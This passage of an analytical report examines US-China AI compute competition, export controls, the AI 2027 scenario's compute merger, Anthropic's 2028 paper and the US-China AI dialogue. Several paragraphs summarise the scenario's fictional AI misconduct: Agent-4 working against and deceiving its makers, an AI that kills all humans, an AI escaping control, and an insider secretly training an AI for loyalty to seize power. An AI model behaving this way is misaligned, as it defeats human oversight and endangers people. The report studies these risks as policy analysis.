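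Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted technological self-reliance long before them. Jin and colleagues note that it was a national priority in China's 13th Five-Year Plan, for 2016 to 2020. Chinese officials also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them, so selling more chips might not have kept Chinese companies dependent. And demand alone won't get Huawei the memory and lithography machines it lacks. China remains 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States, according to Epoch AI. The controls may have made Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips, but Huawei can't yet make enough of them.

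The cost to American companies depends on whether chips are scarce. H200 sales to China are a small part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia loses little while other customers are waiting, because it can sell them the chips it can't send to China. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei began to compete for customers in other countries.

American AI developers face a separate risk from free Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that these models often appear in papers by researchers at American companies but hardly ever in American patents. They suspect that companies use Chinese models more than they disclose, perhaps because of legal and political worries. Nvidia and other technology companies argued in 2026 that the United States needs widely used open models of its own. But Chinese developers might have released their models for free even if there had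 been no export controls, since giving a model away is a common way for a newcomer to win users. The low revenue of Chinese AI companies also suggests that the popularity of their models has so far taken little business from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Chan expects the controls to widen the performance gap in the near term but to make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. He says the real benchmark will be the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 critical for finding out whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

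## Scenarios, exercises and forecasts

No government has yet put most of its country's AI compute behind one developer, so arguments about what would follow rest on imagined cases. The most detailed is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which an American company builds superintelligence while a Chinese rival chases it. It draws on trends, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold.

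### How *AI 2027* concentrates compute

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. China pools its compute first. In mid-2026 it holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best models are six months behind. China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their methods, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. A group led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's compute in 2026 and nearly all of it by August 2027. China's share of world compute slips to 10 per cent over that year, but DeepCent's rises from about 6 per cent to almost 10.

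In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes to have 20 per cent of the world's compute, and all American companies together have 70 per cent. White House officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act if China threatens the American lead. They would take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent.

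The story in *AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills all humans. In the other, a committee of managers and officials votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain returns to a weaker design that people can monitor more easily.

In this slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) in November 2027. He first negotiates with the heads of the other companies, who agree to a soft form of nationalisation in return for places in the project and other concessions. He then effectively shuts down the five leading rivals' AI projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

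The sale leaves the national compute ratio at 7 but raises the leading-project ratio from 2 to 5, a 2.5-fold increase. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase in compute takes about nine months.

Nine months matters a great deal in the story because AI systems now do the research on both sides. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the best model can propose experiments faster than OpenBrain can run them, so the compute available for experiments limits how fast research goes. Dean expects experiments to take 35 per cent of the leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4 per cent in 2024, and running the AI researchers to take only 6 per cent. DeepSeek's engineers made up for a shortage of chips with their skill when they built V3, but in the story human talent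 can no longer do this.

The DPA has not let the government requisition property since 1953, so the August plan goes further than the law allows. The November sale is more plausible because the companies consent. The story leaves out the harder case, in which one of them refuses and sues.

### The scenario against events

Much of this was due to start by late 2026, so it is possible to check the early figures:

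| Measure | *AI 2027* and its compute forecast | Estimates for the real world |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e sold |
| Leading developer's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% of working compute (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
| Leading developer's power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW (OpenAI's internal forecast) |
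| China's share of world compute, 2026 | About 12% | 5–14%, depending on the method |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, 2026 | About 6 months | 4–8 months |
| Largest project's share of Chinese compute, 2026 | Almost 50% | No developer known to be close |

The figures for OpenAI's spending and power come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They suggest that Dean was right about how fast one company could grow. His total for 2026 is probably too low, because he expected all chipmakers to add 25 million H100e that year, but Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone.

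Dean's forecast allowed for Chinese chips, which he placed about three years behind Nvidia's. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, nonetheless criticises the forecast for ignoring Chinese chip production, since Huawei's large systems could in principle rival Nvidia's. Covering Chinese production more fully would hardly have changed his figures up to 2027, because Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power.

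Kokotajlo and colleagues were less accurate about politics. Beijing has not carried out the merger of AI developers that they forecast, and it gave ByteDance and Tencent equal numbers of H200s. This counts against the scenario because they considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They have since pushed back their estimates of when the most advanced systems will arrive. Slower progress could also have delayed the merger, which in the scenario begins only after AI has started to speed up OpenBrain's research.

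The United States also lacks an obvious company to favour. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. In reality, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026. A president who wanted to back the leader would have to choose between the company with the most chips and the company with the best model.

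### What a scenario or a game can test

Writing out a scenario tests whether a plan is coherent. Someone making a general argument for concentrating compute can leave out who sells the chips, who consents and what China does next, but someone writing a month-by-month scenario has to decide all three. The scenario also provides figures for specific dates, which others can check.

A detailed story is a poor guide to probability, however. If it needs six steps, and each is 70 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is about 12 per cent. Scenario writers also choose the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending second because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. It describes how a merger could help a country slow down safely, but is not evidence that a merger would do so.

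Different assumptions can reverse the policy. In *AI 2027*, fear of China leads the government to allocate more compute to OpenBrain. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reply to *AI 2027*, China invades Taiwan and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The severe chip shortage that follows, together with American public anger at AI, leads the president to limit the share of compute that OpenBrain may use.

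Tabletop exercises add players who may do things the authors did not expect. But *AI 2027* does not report who played its 25 or so games, how much compute each side started with, or how many players acting as president chose to merge the companies. The games may have given the authors good ideas, but without these details nobody else can use them as evidence.

A more informative exercise would run the same crisis many times and vary only how compute is divided. Some groups could start with China's chips pooled and others with them scattered, and the organisers could record how often the American team used the Defense Production Act and how often the Chinese team threatened force. The organisers would still have to choose a rule for how compute turns into AI progress, and that rule could determine much of the result. Players also face no real consequences, which may make them bolder than real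 leaders.

### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) compares two outcomes of the competition with China. In the first, Washington tightens chip controls, stops smuggling and remote access, and hinders distillation, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months, while Beijing gains an advantage by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad.

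Anthropic argues that a compute lead compounds, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. It cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. If compute grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold each year, the delay formula gives a lead of 14 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 56. Chinese models have trailed by less than the formula predicts, so even a one-year lead probably requires ending distillation as well as tightening controls.

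Anthropic would profit from these policies. Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its Claude models, and every chip sold to China is one that an American developer can't rent. The company also lobbies for controls. Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic in the Senate that, of the factors Washington could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant in whether China catches up. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for scenarios that the paper leaves out, though it doesn't refute the argument.

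Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the decisive date has now moved to 2028. Ding's research suggests that earlier technologies took decades to change economies and armies. He also doubts that China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

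Much of the dispute depends on how quickly AI transforms national power. If it happens within two years, a one-year lead is enormous, and it matters little that controls push China to build its own chip industry. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build that industry, and the controls may leave Washington with less influence than before. A reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, which is the main reason to expect the shorter period.

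The US government has since adopted part of Anthropic's programme with the remote-access rule of November 2026, and American developers have tightened their safeguards against distillation. If the government enforces the rule and Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated how much China depends on American chips and models.

### Compute in 2031

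Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. In this projection, annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because chipmakers can't get enough of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States ends with just under 70 per cent of capacity, China with 15, Europe with about 5 and everyone else with 11. The forecast draws heavily on work by the group behind *AI 2027*, so the two are not independent.

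Measuring compute by electricity overstates China's share, because its chips do less work per watt. China has about 11 per cent of the world's capacity in gigawatts today but only about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents (H100e). Taken at face value, the 2031 shares would give the United States about 4.7 times as much compute as China. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, that gap alone would put China about two years behind, but if it grew 1.25-fold a year, the delay would be almost seven years. Threefold annual gains in methods would cut those delays to 10 and 14 months. A country that gained an advantage shortly before growth slowed would therefore keep it for longer.

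Europe 2031 also considers a scenario in which European governments triple their region's share of computing power to 15 per cent. World chip output stays the same, since factories already make chips about as fast as they can, so the American share falls by about nine percentage points and the Chinese share by about 1.5. Chip output would also limit a national project.

### One national project or several

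Supporters of a single project argue that it would be faster, safer from spies and easier to restrain. In *AI 2027*, the gain in speed comes from the nine months' worth of compute that OpenBrain gets from its rivals. But a government can pool existing chips only once, and after that the project's computing power can grow only as fast as factories make new ones. The merger also takes time, because engineers have to adapt software to other companies' hardware and, in the story, ambitious executives compete for posts.

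China's experience in the scenario supports the argument about security. Its spies steal the Agent-2 model from OpenBrain in February 2027. American hackers retaliate against DeepCent but do little damage, because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. One guarded site may well be easier to defend than many company offices and rented data centres. But a single successful spy there could take everything, and a large, visible site would also attract sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn.

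The case for a single government-led project is stronger when the aim is restraint. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to an American competitor, while a government in charge of the only leading project could slow the whole American frontier. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race with fewer teams is usually safer. The danger is that a few people would make the decision for everyone. OpenBrain's slowdown passes by only two votes, and if the committee had chosen badly, no other American developer would have had enough compute to try a different approach.

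Someone who controls the merged project could also use it to seize power. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, supervises the most capable AI in the country. The scenario describes how one of them could take power by secretly training the AI to be loyal to him, or by using his office to give it orders that it obeys without question. To prevent this, the committee lets every member read the others' exchanges with the AI and requires the full committee to approve changes to its instructions. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the members ever return their power to elected institutions. Supporters of a merger can reply that an unsupervised private company with superintelligence would be at least as dangerous.

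A merger also removes the rivals that David Sacks expected to replace any company that failed. In the story, the president closes the rival projects weeks after OpenBrain's model has deceived its makers, and the rivals' leaders trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. Some of the rivals' staff join the merged project, but the country still commits most of its compute to the company whose methods have just failed.

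Once OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute in the scenario, Chinese leaders fear that they can never catch up. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if Washington refuses. China had already pooled its own chips in the scenario, which defenders of the merger could cite in its favor. China has not done so in reality, so an American merger in the near future would come first and would give Beijing a reason to follow.

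Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that governments will treat AI companies as a strategic industry, much like uranium mining, without fully nationalising them. Common rules for all frontier developers could provide much of the security and some of the restraint that supporters of a single project want. They would not provide the extra compute that a merger would, so the case for a full merger depends on whether gaining nine months is worth losing independent developers.

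### Spending a lead on caution

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants a large lead so that democracies have room to slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* describes a January essay in which he also wanted democracies to outpace autocracies but move carefully.

A simple formula shows how much caution a lead can pay for. If the leader is L months ahead and works at a fraction s of its normal pace, while the rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts

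L ÷ (1 − s) months

With an eight-month lead, American developers could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen. A four-month lead would halve those times. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months would allow a complete stop of one to two years. The lead would last longer if the rival had been learning from the leader's models, because the slowdown would leave it less to copy.

In AI 2027, the compute OpenBrain gains from the merger lets it regain the lead it loses by slowing down. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when it gives up Agent-4, but that lead is gone by December 2027. Its safer model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. With five times DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain moves ahead again, and by February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. This result also depends on researchers solving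 the safety problem within about three months, and AI 2027 calls its technical assumptions optimistic.

The leader may not use its advantage this way. Once OpenBrain is ahead again, its AI offers the president a choice between a compromise with China and an all-out race, and he chooses the race. Officials who have spent years arguing that China must not catch up would find it hard to deliberately let China narrow the gap.

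The rival may not slow down either. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same faults as Agent-4, but it can't pause without falling further behind. It settles for a safety method that barely reduces performance, and that method fails. A reckless developer in second place could also build an AI that escapes its control, but the race model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves this danger out because it lets only the winner's system cause a disaster. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of Amodei's January essay, asked what evidence could persuade China to stop, and the question has no clear answer yet.

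An agreement to slow down together would avoid this problem if each side could check on the other. The simplest method in *AI 2027* is for inspectors to confirm that chips are switched off. A country might hide a few data centres, but if these held 5 per cent of its former compute, it could do research at only about 5 per cent of its former speed. Both sides could tolerate that for a few months, but a long pause would favour whichever side cheated more successfully. Alternatively, devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing, which would let ordinary work continue. Ding warns that tighter chip controls could undermine such cooperation.

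### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing now hold official talks on AI, though on a much narrower subject. Their negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

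The two governments still have to decide which AI incidents count as serious. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could be one trigger. Each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on major physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

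Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Anthropic likewise expects better talks if the American lead is large. Ding replies that the controls needed to enlarge the lead would damage the talks.

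In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had set up the dialogue and were establishing the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round due by November took place.

Nothing announced so far limits either country's compute or the pace of its research. The channel could still make a large compute lead less dangerous. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally damaged an American data centre, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington it was an accident before Washington mistook the damage for sabotage and retaliated.
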